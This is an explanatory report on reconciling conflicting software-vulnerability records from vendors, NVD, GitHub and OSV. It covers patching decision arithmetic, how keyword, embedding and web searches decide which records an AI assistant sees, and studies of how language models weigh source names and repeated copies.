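| Fixed version | Checking the disputed releases for the repair | The maker, or the Linux distribution for its own packages |
| Start of the affected range | Finding the change that introduced the flaw | A maker or reviewer who states and explains a starting version |
| Severity vector | Evidence for each disputed rating | Whoever gives a specific reason for the rating |
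| Urgency for one organisation | Facts about its own systems | Nobody's published score alone |

Few administrators have the time to apply these distinctions. *Navigating the Patchwork*, by Thompson, Boshar and colleagues, summarises earlier research in which system administrators had trouble telling whose advisories were reliable. In one survey, few administrators assessed the risk to their own systems, because it took too much work and they lacked the expertise. They relied on published severity ratings instead. Stenberg's remedy is therefore hard to put into practice.

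Advisories are not easy to compare. Thompson and colleagues looked for advisories from 718 organisations, which were CNAs and makers of industrial or medical equipment, and found public ones from 460. Only 30 of the 460 offered a format that a program can readily process. Of the organisations that used CVSS, 95% didn't add environmental ratings.

Administrators use more than one source. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) describes a survey of 102 administrators in which 78% learned of updates from security advisories, 71% from vendors' direct notices, 53% from professional mailing lists and 52% from online forums. They used at least two and a half sources each on average, though they may not have checked them against one another.

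### Patching without knowing who is right

An administrator doesn't need to know which record is right to make a reasonable decision. It makes sense to patch when

probability of being affected × loss if affected and unpatched > cost of patching

The threshold is the cost divided by the loss. If the cost is 1 and the loss is 50, in the same unit, the threshold is 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. The loss has to allow for the chance that nobody attacks, so damage of 5,000 with a 1% chance of attack counts as an expected loss of 50. A chance that low is plausible, since Chavarría cites an analysis in which attackers had exploited about 0.9% of the flaws published in 2024.

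In the invented example, the vendor and NVD list version 2.4.8 as affected. GitHub doesn't, and OSV copies GitHub. With a 2% threshold, a user should stay on 2.4.8 only if they are more than 98% sure that the vendor and NVD are both wrong. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure without checking the code.

Suppose the vendor, NVD and GitHub each misjudge a given release 10% of the time, independently, and that before seeing any record the user gives 2.4.8 a 50% chance of having the flaw. If 2.4.8 does have the flaw, the chance of this pattern of records is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The probability that 2.4.8 is affected is therefore 0.081 ÷ (0.081 + 0.009), or 90%. Staying on 2.4.8 has an expected loss of 45, compared with a loss of 1 for upgrading.

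The user should upgrade to 2.4.9, which is fixed according to all the records. Moving to 2.4.7, the fixed version in GitHub's record, would leave the user on another disputed release.

### Taking the union of all ranges

The union rule treats a release as affected if any independent record lists it. In the invented example, the union matches NVD's range, the nine releases before 2.4.9. OPSWAT instead flags only the versions that a vendor names. If a missed flaw costs fifty times as much as an upgrade, that approach looks wrong for the older Java releases, since OPSWAT itself says there is good reason to suspect them.

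The union rule follows from the low threshold. Version 1.9.0 is on NVD's list but not on the vendor's or GitHub's. With the same 10% error rates, the probability that it has the flaw is 0.009 ÷ 0.090, or 10%. That is five times the 2% threshold, so one record listing the version is enough to justify an upgrade even when two others omit it. If a third independent record also omitted it, the probability would fall to about 1.2% and the union rule would no longer be worth following, but there are rarely that many truly independent records.

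This calculation assumes that NVD's analyst had some evidence about 1.9.0. The analyst may often have had none, since Qi and colleagues found that NVD's ranges usually start too early. If the analyst marks every early release as affected by default, the listing adds no information, and only the vendor's and GitHub's answers count. The probability is then 0.01 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2%.

| Release | Probability of having the flaw | Expected loss from staying | Cost of upgrading |
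|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.8 | 90% | 45 | 1 |
| 1.9.0, if NVD's analyst checked the early releases | 10% | 5 | 1 |
| 1.9.0, if the analyst included them by default | 1.2% | 0.6 | 1 |

So the union rule is sound when the end of the range is disputed, but doubtful when nobody investigated the start. Suppose a company spends 100 to upgrade 100 programs because of such default listings. If only one of them had the flaw, the company avoided a loss of 50, and it would have needed two flawed programs to break even.

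Some upgrades are harder than others. Going from 1.9.0 to 2.4.9 means moving to a new major version, which may break other software. If we rate the burden of that upgrade at 10, the threshold rises to 20%, so a 10% chance of being affected doesn't justify it. The union rule also lets anyone who can publish a false record cause needless upgrades.

Taking the highest severity score in the same way would be less useful. Administrators use severity to decide what to patch first, which is harder when more flaws are rated critical. Chavarría cites figures from FIRST on a policy of patching every flaw scored 7 or above. Attackers exploited only about 4% of those flaws in the following 30 days. False urgency can also do damage. Stenberg describes users who deleted parts of their operating system to silence a scanner's alerts.

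### A procedure for reconciling records

A person or a program can apply all this in four steps:

1. **Group by alias.** Collect the records that declare themselves aliases, such as CURL-CVE-2022-42915 and CVE-2022-42915, and check that their descriptions match, because some aliases are wrong.
2. **Collapse copies.** Trace each value to whoever first supplied it and count that source once. Croft and colleagues note that earlier comparisons found the databases fairly consistent largely because they drew on overlapping sources.
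3. **Compare each field.** Expand version ranges into lists of releases and compare severity vectors one rating at a time. Set gaps aside. If a quick look at the code or a stated reason settles a conflict, use it.
4. **Report the remaining conflict with its sources.** Give each value, who supplied it and what the difference means for the version in use, and then recommend an action.

For version 2.4.8, a good answer would be: "The vendor and NVD list 2.4.8 as affected and 2.4.9 as fixed. GitHub lists 2.4.7 as the fixed version, and OSV copies GitHub. Nobody has checked the code, so I recommend upgrading to 2.4.9."

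## Which records a search puts in front of the assistant

An assistant can give an answer like that only if its search has returned the records from the vendor, NVD and GitHub. The search picks a few documents from a collection that may hold hundreds of thousands, usually before the language model has read any of them. If the search misses the one record with the right fixed version, the model can't compare the other records with it.

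Developers give assistants four main ways to find records: a direct query to one database, a keyword search, a search by similarity of meaning, and an open web search. Many systems combine them. A source's authority matters most in a direct query, because the developer chooses the database. It has almost no effect on keyword and similarity searches, which rank documents by their text.

### A direct query to one database

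In a direct query, the assistant's software sends an identifier or package name to a database, which returns the matching record. The developer has already chosen which database to trust, and that choice applies to every flaw. An assistant that queries only GitHub will report the fixed version GitHub lists, with no sign that the vendor lists a different one.

GitHub lets assistants search its advisories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to outside tools. A copy of the code on Glama, a directory of MCP connections, shows that the search can filter by GHSA identifier and returns only reviewed advisories unless the assistant requests another type. GitHub's general programming interface has the same default, according to a copy of its documentation that AprovanLabs hosts. The default gives some weight to authority, because a curator has checked every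 advisory it returns. But most of GitHub's advisories are unreviewed, so the database may have an entry for a flaw even when the default search finds nothing.

Microsoft publishes another connection to the same data. It searches a local copy of GitHub's database, according to Glama's *Microsoft GitHub Advisory MCP Server*, so its answers can be no newer than that copy's last update.

Security Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for security staff, draws on plugins that users can switch on or off. Microsoft tells users to make sure its own Threat Intelligence plugin is on. Microsoft says this plugin can look up a flaw by CVE number and fetch its details and the steps for dealing with it. The plugin has since been widened to cover several of Microsoft's threat databases. Customers can also add outside sources, such as Censys, GreyNoise and Intel 471. Microsoft suggests a prompt for Intel 471 that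 requests a vulnerability report by CVE number. Two companies using Security Copilot may therefore get different records of the same flaw if they have switched on different plugins.

Microsoft also shows a panel for CVE-2023-6119 with the flaw's severity and affected versions side by side. A user who knows which plugin supplied such values still can't tell from that who first worked them out, since a plugin may pass on another organisation's score, as NVD does with scores from CNAs.

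Some research systems have similarly narrow sources. *ReVul-CoT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that predicts severity using a local collection built from sources such as NVD and a catalogue of weakness types. Such a program will probably score vulnerabilities as NVD does, including in ways that vendors dispute.

A direct query also fails if the program uses the wrong kind of identifier. In *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) collected 159 reviewed GitHub advisories and looked up their CVE numbers in OSV.dev. Only 23 lookups found a record. OSV regularly imports advisories from GitHub, so it probably had most of the 159 under their GHSA identifiers, where a program that followed the aliases would have found them. Bacellar concludes instead that OSV covers few of GitHub's advisories, which is hard to reconcile with those imports.

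### Keyword search

A keyword search scores each document on the words it shares with the question. BM25 is a standard formula for this. CRVA-TGRAG, a research system that answers questions about CVE records, uses it, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War within A Decade*, give it in full. For each word in the question:

- Score = rarity × f × (k1 + 1) ÷ [f + k1 × (1 − b + b × length ÷ average length)]
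- Rarity = log[(N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5) + 1]

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The setting k1 controls how quickly extra repetitions lose their value, and b controls how much a document's length lowers its score. The program adds up the scores for all the words.

Rare words count for much more than common ones. In a collection of 340,000 documents, an identifier that appears in four of them has a rarity of 11.2, compared with 0.7 for a word that appears in half. If a short question contains a CVE number, that number will usually decide the order of the results. (This assumes that the program treats the number as one word. Some programs split it at the hyphens.)

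Suppose a user asks about one CVE number and the collection has four documents about that flaw. The average document length is 200 words, k1 is 1.2 and b is 0.75. The rarity factor is the same for all four, so we can leave it out of the comparison.

| Document | Length in words | Times it names the CVE number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary on another website | 150 | 5 | 1.84 |
| NVD entry | 60 | 1 | 1.40 |
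| Vendor's bulletin | 3,000 | 2 | 0.28 |
| Advisory indexed only under its GHSA identifier | Any | 0 | 0 |

The first three scores work out as follows:

- Summary: 5 × 2.2 ÷ [5 + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75)] = 11 ÷ 5.975 = 1.84
- NVD entry: 1 × 2.2 ÷ [1 + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3)] = 2.2 ÷ 1.57 = 1.40
- Vendor's bulletin: 2 × 2.2 ÷ [2 + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 15)] = 4.4 ÷ 15.8 = 0.28

The summary ranks first because it is short and repeats the CVE number. The formula doesn't account for who wrote a document or whether it is correct, so the summary would rank first even if its author had copied the wrong fixed version. The vendor's bulletin would have to mention the CVE number 25 times to outrank the NVD entry. The GitHub-style advisory may have the best version range of the four, but this search can't find it by CVE number.

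Real records share some of these features. *HackerSignal* (Ampel and Samtani, 2026) gathered 7.45 million security documents from 64 public sources. NVD's descriptions averaged 47 words and GitHub's advisories 111. Every NVD row included a CVE number, but only 5% of the GitHub rows did. Bacellar similarly found a CVE number in the text of only 6 of the 159 advisories. In the sample record in GitHub's documentation, the CVE number has its own field, next to the GHSA identifier. If a developer indexes only the description, a search for the CVE number will find NVD's entry and miss GitHub's. Indexing the CVE field as well avoids the problem.

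Nicknames cause a similar failure. Ampel and Samtani found that some searches missed the NVD entry because the text used an informal name, such as Log4Shell, while the entry had only the formal identifier. Others missed because the text included a product version that wasn't in NVD's description.

### Search by similarity of meaning

In a similarity search, an embedding model converts each document into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The software converts the question in the same way and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to it. A similarity search can therefore match "an attacker can crash the server" with "denial of service", even though the two phrases share no words. As in keyword search, a source's authority doesn't affect the results unless the developer adds it separately.

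The method handles identifiers badly. A CVE number is only a label, so the model can learn almost nothing about the flaw from it. Models also split text into short pieces, and two neighbouring numbers share most of theirs. The flaws are often alike too, because a CNA may give consecutive numbers to several bugs in one product. For example, CVE-2023-27535 and CVE-2023-27538 are both curl flaws that involve wrongly reused connections, like CVE-2023-27536, whose score Stenberg disputed. Zhou and colleagues blame this similarity between neighbours for many retrieval errors. The search can return an accurate record of the wrong flaw, with a version range that looks plausible.

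The weakness extends beyond software flaws. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which similarity searches performed poorly on questions about less common people, places and things. Most CVE numbers are rarer than any of these. The paper itself tests a related preference for documents that contain an expected answer.

Ampel and Samtani's results are more favourable to similarity search. They searched 340,536 NVD descriptions for the entry matching each of 1,990 advisories, exploits and other texts. The best similarity model had the right entry in its top ten for 82% of the texts, compared with 72% for BM25. About a quarter of the texts included the right CVE number, but removing the numbers barely changed any method's results. Copied wording helped more, since 46% of the texts shared at least 100 consecutive characters with the right NVD description.

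These searches used whole documents as queries, so the CVE number was one clue among many. It matters more in a short question such as "Which version fixes CVE-2023-27536?", where little else distinguishes the flaw from similar ones. The effect of copied wording, however, probably carries over to assistants. A search combining both methods scored 0.95 for GitHub's advisories and 0.29 for texts from ExploitDB, where 1 means that the right entry always came first. If documents that copy NVD are this easy to match with NVD's entry, a search that returns one will tend to return the others, and a vendor's differently worded bulletin may rank below them all.

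#### Finding the vendor's release note

Bacellar tested this kind of mismatch by pairing each of the 159 advisories with the release note in which the developers announced the fix. None of the notes contained the CVE number. The questions took the form "Is this product still affected by this CVE?" The table shows how often the note appeared among the first five results.

| Search method | Question with the product and CVE number | Question that only describes the flaw |
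|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 64.1% | 13.8% |
| MiniLM, a small embedding model | 13.2% | 27.0% |
| E5-large, a larger embedding model | 6.9% | 25.2% |

BM25 probably did well on the first kind of question because it could match the product's name. The embedding models matched the question with advisories, which also discuss vulnerabilities, and ranked the release notes far lower. For MiniLM, the median rank of the right note was 1,847 out of 2,318 documents. When the question only described the flaw, all three methods still ranked the advisory in the top five at least 93% of the time, but they usually missed the note.

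The user's phrasing therefore affects which record the search returns, and using a larger embedding model does not prevent this. The exact ranks are less meaningful, because 2,000 of the 2,318 documents were artificial advisories that Bacellar added as distractors. The search results still led to wrong answers in a further test. GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, received MiniLM's results and answered that the flaw was unpatched for 39% of the questions, although a fix existed for every one.

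#### Short documents and repeated names

Similarity searches can also favour a document's form over its content. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents from Wikipedia text and changed one feature at a time, with 250 questions for each comparison. The embedding models gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, named the subject near the beginning, repeated the name or spelled it exactly as in the question. The researchers then combined these features in a document without the answer and compared it with a document that contained the answer. The models gave the higher score to the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.

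The tests used general questions and older embedding models, so current security assistants may do better. But the same features put the short summary first in the BM25 example, so switching from keywords to vectors wouldn't reliably move the vendor's bulletin to the top.

#### Combining the two methods

Many developers use both methods so that each covers some of the other's failures. *VulTriage* (2026) describes a vulnerable-code detector that adds a weighted keyword score to the similarity score to match differently worded descriptions without dropping exact terms such as "buffer overflow".

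*Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a program that recognises a CVE number by its pattern and adds 1.0 to the score of every document containing it. If the original scores run from 0 to 1, this moves every document with the right number above every document without it, which should stop a neighbouring flaw from coming first. But the vendor's bulletin and an inaccurate copy of it get the same bonus, and a record that lists only a GHSA identifier gets none.

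### When a document is split

Developers usually split long documents into passages before indexing them, because one vector can't represent many pages in detail and a language model can read only a limited amount. In the BM25 example, splitting would help the vendor's bulletin at first. If the average length stays at 200 words, a 200-word passage that names the CVE number twice scores 1.38, compared with 0.28 for the whole bulletin.

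The version range may be in a different passage from the description. Many bulletins describe the flaw at the beginning and list the affected products in a table further down. If the table doesn't repeat the CVE number, its passage scores 0 for that number. The assistant then gets the vendor's description without the vendor's versions, and the only range it has may be from NVD's entry, which is short enough not to be split. If a bulletin covers several flaws, the search may return the description of one with the version table of another.

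Zhou and colleagues try to keep each CVE record together. Their program compares the meaning of successive pieces of text and cuts where the difference is above the 90th percentile. It also labels the larger document that each passage came from with its CVE number, so the number isn't lost when the passage doesn't mention it. The researchers illustrated the splitting with only nine CVE records joined into one file, which is too few to show how it would work on long vendor bulletins.

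Where the answer sits in a document also affects whether keyword search or similarity search works better. In *SAGE* (2026), a test of search tools for research agents, the keyword method BM25 beat similarity search on documents averaging about 13,400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Similarity search had done better in an earlier test, BrowseComp-Plus, whose documents were half as long. In that test, the first 512 tokens of a relevant document were enough to answer 86.5% of the questions. A vendor's bulletin with its version table near the end is more like the documents in *SAGE*, so a program that reads only the opening of each document is likely to miss the table.

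### The cut-off after the first few results

The software passes only the highest-ranked results to the model. If the limit in the BM25 example is two, the model gets the summary and the NVD entry but not the vendor's bulletin. If the summary's author copied the version range from NVD, the two documents match, and nothing in them shows that the vendor disagrees. The model may treat the copied range as confirmation.

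*RAVEN* (Gadey, Liu and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes an especially strict limit on search results. Its program repairs vulnerable code by imitating earlier fixes. It runs four BM25 searches on different descriptions of the flaw, and each search returns only its best match. A language model then chooses at most one of the four. The researchers worry that several fixes at once would confuse the model that writes the repair. A limit of one result is reasonable when the program needs one good example to imitate, but it would hide the conflict when records disagree about the fixed version.

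In Bacellar's test with CVE numbers, raising the limit from 5 results to 20 increased MiniLM's success rate only from 13.2% to 21.4%, because most of the missing release notes were far down the list.

Following links between records worked much better. Bacellar's alternative used BM25 to find the advisory from a description of the flaw, then fetched the release note using the CVE number stored with that advisory. This put the right note in the top five for 97.5% of the questions. Bacellar had paired the advisories and notes beforehand, so the result doesn't show that a program could easily find such links. But the databases already list many aliases, and an assistant that has found one record could use them to fetch the others.

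### CRVA-TGRAG and changes over time

Zhou and colleagues designed CRVA-TGRAG for conflicts between older and newer versions of a CVE record. They describe 1,260 before-and-after pairs, but when explaining how they selected the data, they give 1,060 high-severity flaws and don't explain the difference. The search weights BM25 at 0.75 and vectors at 0.25 because the questions contain CVE numbers. In a second stage, they trained the language model to prefer the newer version.

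In the paper's results table, correctness rose from 0.36 to 0.88 and faithfulness from 0.49 to 0.76. Correctness measures agreement with the reference answer, and faithfulness measures how much of the answer the retrieved text supports. The paper's prose swaps the two labels, but the table is probably right. Its 0.36 belongs to Claude 3.5 Haiku answering without any retrieved text, so that figure can't measure faithfulness to such text.

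The two increases also have different starting points. The 0.49 comes from CRVA-TGRAG before the extra training, when it already had the improved search. To see what the search contributed, it is better to compare results for the same language model:

| System | Correctness | Share of the reference answer that the retrieved text supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with a basic search | 0.28 | 0.01 |
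| GPT-4o-mini with the improved search | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Mistral 8B with the improved search and extra training | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Most of the gain in correctness came with the improved search. The basic search hardly ever found the right text. This is consistent with the problem of neighbouring CVE numbers, but a result as low as 0.01 might also mean the set-up was faulty. Even the improved search found support for less than half of the reference answer.

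CRVA-TGRAG settles conflicts between older and newer information, and the researchers count the newer information as correct. That rule doesn't help when a vendor and GitHub currently list different software versions as fixed. The system also indexes only official records from the CVE programme and NVD, so it wouldn't normally find a conflict with a separate vendor advisory or with OSV.

### Open web search

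An assistant with web access can reach all of these sources, but a search engine's ranking determines which ones come first. Search engines keep the details of their ranking private. They generally consider a page's wording and the links to it from other sites, which favors well-known sites. A site's overall authority therefore affects the ranking indirectly, but a respected site can still display an old score or an incomplete version range.

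Zhou and colleagues consider web search a promising addition to their system but warn that it can return irrelevant or outdated pages and that people can manipulate the rankings. Outdated pages are a particular problem for vulnerability records because an assistant may find a copy of a score that NVD has since dropped.

A developer can restrict the search to chosen sites, such as NVD's and the vendor's. This restores some of the control of a direct query, but the developer again has to decide in advance whose records to trust. No one seems to have published a count of how often assistants that search the open web retrieve a vendor's advisory, NVD's entry or someone else's copy.

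## How a language model chooses between conflicting records

When a language model's input contains two conflicting records, its answer depends partly on the names attached to them and partly on how often each value appears. There seems to be no published test of which record a model follows when given conflicting NVD, GitHub and OSV records. The evidence comes from invented biographies, news claims, products and hotels, so applying it to vulnerability records is an inference.

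### Measuring the effect of a source's name

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact. The models, which anyone can download and run, came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers started with 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to create 7,440 conflicting pairs. Because the entities were fictional, there was no right answer for a model to have learned in training. The changed values were also about as plausible as the originals. Without any sources, the models picked the changed value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time.

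Each prompt contained the two tables, a question and two possible answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter, first with no sources and then with an invented source above each table. The measure is:

- P(A) = p(A) ÷ [p(A) + p(B)]
- Source preference = P(A) with the sources named − P(A) without them

Suppose a model gives the letter A a raw probability p of 0.54 and the letter B 0.36 when neither table has a source. Then P(A) is 0.54 ÷ 0.90, or 60%. If P(A) rises to 70% when table A comes from a government agency and table B from a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. "Preference" means only this shift in probability, which the researchers averaged over all the pairs.

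They also ran every pair in both orders, because many of the models strongly favoured the table in one position. An assistant gets its search results in only one order. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* and found a consistent bias towards evidence that came earlier in the input. If the same bias affects vulnerability records, a record that ranks first in the search also has an advantage when the model chooses between records.

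### Government over newspapers, newspapers over individuals

All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked as having no source. When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. This order persisted when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instructions or replaced the letters A and B with numbers.

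The models also preferred newspapers with a large circulation and accounts with many followers. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just reacting to large numbers. Age, gender and academic titles had only weak effects.

None of the invented sources was a software vendor or a vulnerability database, so the ranking doesn't show where a vendor, NVD or GitHub would place. A model might give NVD extra weight because it belongs to a government institute. That would often be a mistake when records disagree about which version fixes a vulnerability, because the vendor is usually the better source.

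Asking a model which source it trusts does not reliably show which one it will follow. Schuster and colleagues asked models this directly for 195 combinations of model and source pair. In 139 combinations, the stated preference was for the same source as the measured preference, but stronger. In 38, the model said it preferred one source but measurably favored the other.

### Declining to answer

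Nothing in the two tables could settle the conflict, so a careful reader would decline to choose. Schuster and colleagues repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered". The table gives the average probability each model assigned to that option.

| Model | No sources named | Sources named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.4% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.9% | 41.5% |
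| Qwen2.5 72B | 29.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| The other seven models | 0.2% to 2.9% | 0.2% to 3.8% |

More than half the models almost never abstained. Larger models generally abstained more often, but size doesn't fully explain the difference, since OLMo 2 32B gave that option only 0.2%. Naming the sources had no consistent effect. The models that chose a record followed much the same ranking of sources as before.

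Newer models may notice conflicts more often without handling them well. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on contradictory records about a user. When the record had switched back and forth, the models recounted the history accurately but didn't treat it as a reason to doubt a firm recommendation. An assistant with the same weakness might list both 2.4.7 and 2.4.9 as fixed versions, then recommend one without taking the other record into account.

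### Extra copies and extra sources

If two records agree and a third doesn't, a model could be responding to the number of sources or to how often it reads the same text. Schuster and colleagues ran three tests to separate these effects. In each, a government agency gave one value and social media users gave another. The shift is the change from the model's preference when each side had one table and one name.

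| How the social media value appeared | Copies of the table | Different names | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tables, each under its own name | 2 | 2 | 33.90 points |
| Two tables under the same name | 2 | 1 | 30.04 points |
| One table under both names | 1 | 2 | 6.17 points |

Every model switched to the social media value in the first two tests but stayed with the government agency's value in the third. A second copy of the table moved the models by about 30 points, even though it brought no new source, while a second name added only about 4 to 6 points. These figures are averages of absolute changes, so the split is approximate. The models gave too much weight to repetition and too little to a second person who agreed.

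A repeated table without any source also beat a single table with one in most of the models.

#### When every report agrees

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) studied the effect of repeating a claim when no report contradicts it. They showed four models one or more invented news reports of a claim and asked whether the claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted 80 false claims about invented people.

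| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three reworded reports, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% |

Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B, and their results are hard to reconcile. In the earlier test, repeating a table under the same name changed the model's answer. Here, three copies of a claim from a single outlet had no such effect, and the model accepted the claim only when the copies came from different outlets. The reason could be that choosing between two answers is a different task from judging one claim, or that Metales and colleagues used a compressed version of the model. The disagreement matters less for GitHub and OSV, because their records have the same content under different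 names, and in both studies that combination influenced the model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with exact copies, where the rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. But it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, although nothing showed that they were independent. A stronger model might therefore discount OSV's copy of a GitHub advisory but still treat a website's rewritten version as independent confirmation.

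Copies also made the models less likely to answer "unsure" when they had that option. The share of claims for which phi4 did so fell from 68% after one report to 4% after three copies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 89% to 41%.

Facts learned in training offer a model some protection against false claims. After seeing three copies of a claim, phi4 accepted only 24% of false claims that contradicted well-known facts, compared with 90% of those about invented people. But it also accepted only 20% of genuine updates to the well-known facts. A newly published flaw is more like the invented people, since it isn't in the model's training data. With an old flaw such as Log4Shell, the greater danger may be that the model rejects a correct revision.

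### When GitHub's value arrives twice

In the invented example, the vendor lists 2.4.9 as the fixed version, while GitHub and OSV list 2.4.7. If a search returns all three records, the model reads 2.4.9 once and 2.4.7 twice, even though OSV copied its version number from GitHub.

This case is closest to the test with two tables under two names. Suppose a model reading only the vendor's and GitHub's records would give the vendor's value 60%. If the average shift of 33.90 points carried over unchanged, adding OSV's copy would reduce that to about 26%, and the model would recommend 2.4.7. The user would then be running a release that the vendor lists as vulnerable, even though OSV's copy added no new evidence about it.

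That calculation is an inference, and Schuster and colleagues used no security data. There are several reasons why the real effect could be smaller:

- The models had to answer with one letter and couldn't reason first. An assistant that works through the records step by step might notice that OSV credits GitHub.
- The models date from 2024 and 2025, and all of them are open-weight. Neither repetition study includes a model released in 2026.
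- The repeated value came from social media users, while GitHub and OSV are established databases. If a model already ranked them above the vendor, it wouldn't need the second copy to pick 2.4.7.
- The tables had identical layouts. A GitHub page and an OSV file can look quite different, even with the same version range inside.

If the search also returns NVD's record, each value appears twice. Without OSV's copy, 2.4.9 would have a two-to-one majority. The study didn't test such a tie.

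A developer could instead merge the GitHub and OSV records into one entry that names both databases. That would resemble the third test, in which the shift was only 6.17 points.

### Instructions and training against repetition

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to be influenced by simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model returned to the ranking it had followed without repetition. The instruction helped less when the two copies had different names, as GitHub and OSV would, than when they had the same name.

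A more specific instruction can make a model overcorrect. Metales and colleagues told the models that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. With three copies, this had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4, but it lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance rate from 100% to 79% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to zero. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been counting sources, three reprints should have had the same weight as a single report, for which its rate was 64%. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people. A note that OSV copies GitHub might similarly lead a model to dismiss GitHub's value altogether, even where GitHub is right.

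#### Training one small model

Schuster and colleagues also tried to train the effect away in Gemma 3 4B, one of their smallest models. They kept the original model unchanged as a "teacher" and trained a "student" copy to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. The training reduced this quantity:

- Loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without a repeat, student without a repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher without a repeat, student with a repeat)

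D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary inputs. The second term, which has four times the weight, penalises changes in the student's answer caused by a repeated table.

The training data had newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the final test had government agencies and social media users, so the student couldn't succeed by memorising the source types. The researchers averaged the results over seven training runs.

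| Conflict | Shift from repetition before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 points | 9.55 points | 79.2% |
| Government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 78.3% |

In the first case, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government agency. A prompt about credibility also contributed to these figures, so training alone doesn't account for the whole reduction. Nobody has shown that the method works on larger models or on real documents.

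It could also make a model ignore useful evidence in vulnerability records. If the vendor and NVD independently found that 2.4.9 is the fixed version, their agreement is evidence for that version. A model that has learned to disregard repeated values might disregard this agreement along with OSV's copy.

#### Removing the copies first

A program can also remove copies before the model reads anything. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news in which false claims arrived with ten copies each. They showed each model only the earliest report from each group of detected copies. The share of false claims accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, and the share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

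The weak point is detecting that one report was derived from another. A program that compared wording linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of the 600 rewrites by language models. A second method, which checked the later report for new names or numbers, caught most of the rewrites but only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source.

Vulnerability databases make some copied records easier to recognize. OSV's copy of a GitHub advisory normally keeps the GHSA identifier, so a program can match the two without comparing their wording. A blog post that restates the fixed version from GitHub's advisory in its own words has no such identifier.

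Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicates would have solved the problem in their simple tests. They add that it is harder with real documents, and that a program shouldn't do it without considering the sources. Here, a program that merged every record listing 2.4.9 would count the vendor and NVD as one source.

### Models choosing among products, papers and hotels

Models' preferences for real, named sources also affect what they select. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, on items with equivalent content but different source names. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with one another.

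The models' preferences depended on the subject. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. By analogy, a model might favour NVD for a severity score and GitHub for the version range of a JavaScript package, which would be fairly sensible.

Khan and colleagues also gave the models three real news articles on each of 3,855 events. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes strengthened their preference. But in a separate test with Amazon sellers, telling GPT-4.1 Nano to focus on price raised how often it chose the cheapest seller from 48.4% to 70%. Telling an assistant that handles vulnerabilities to take the fixed version from the vendor's advisory may therefore work better than asking it to be impartial.

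In those experiments the researchers supplied the items, but *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that searched the web themselves, among them GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models handled 4,822 requests for products, hotels and academic papers. Each search returned up to ten results, and the researchers showed the models every list in all its rotations so that each result appeared once in each position.

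All 12 models favoured some websites and avoided others, even when the results met the same requirements. The researchers then looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement more than the other, and counted the cases where the model picked only one of the two. When the worse result came from a favoured site and the better one from an avoided site, the median model picked the worse one 68% of the time. This fell to 2% when the sites were reversed, and was 19% when both sites were neutral.

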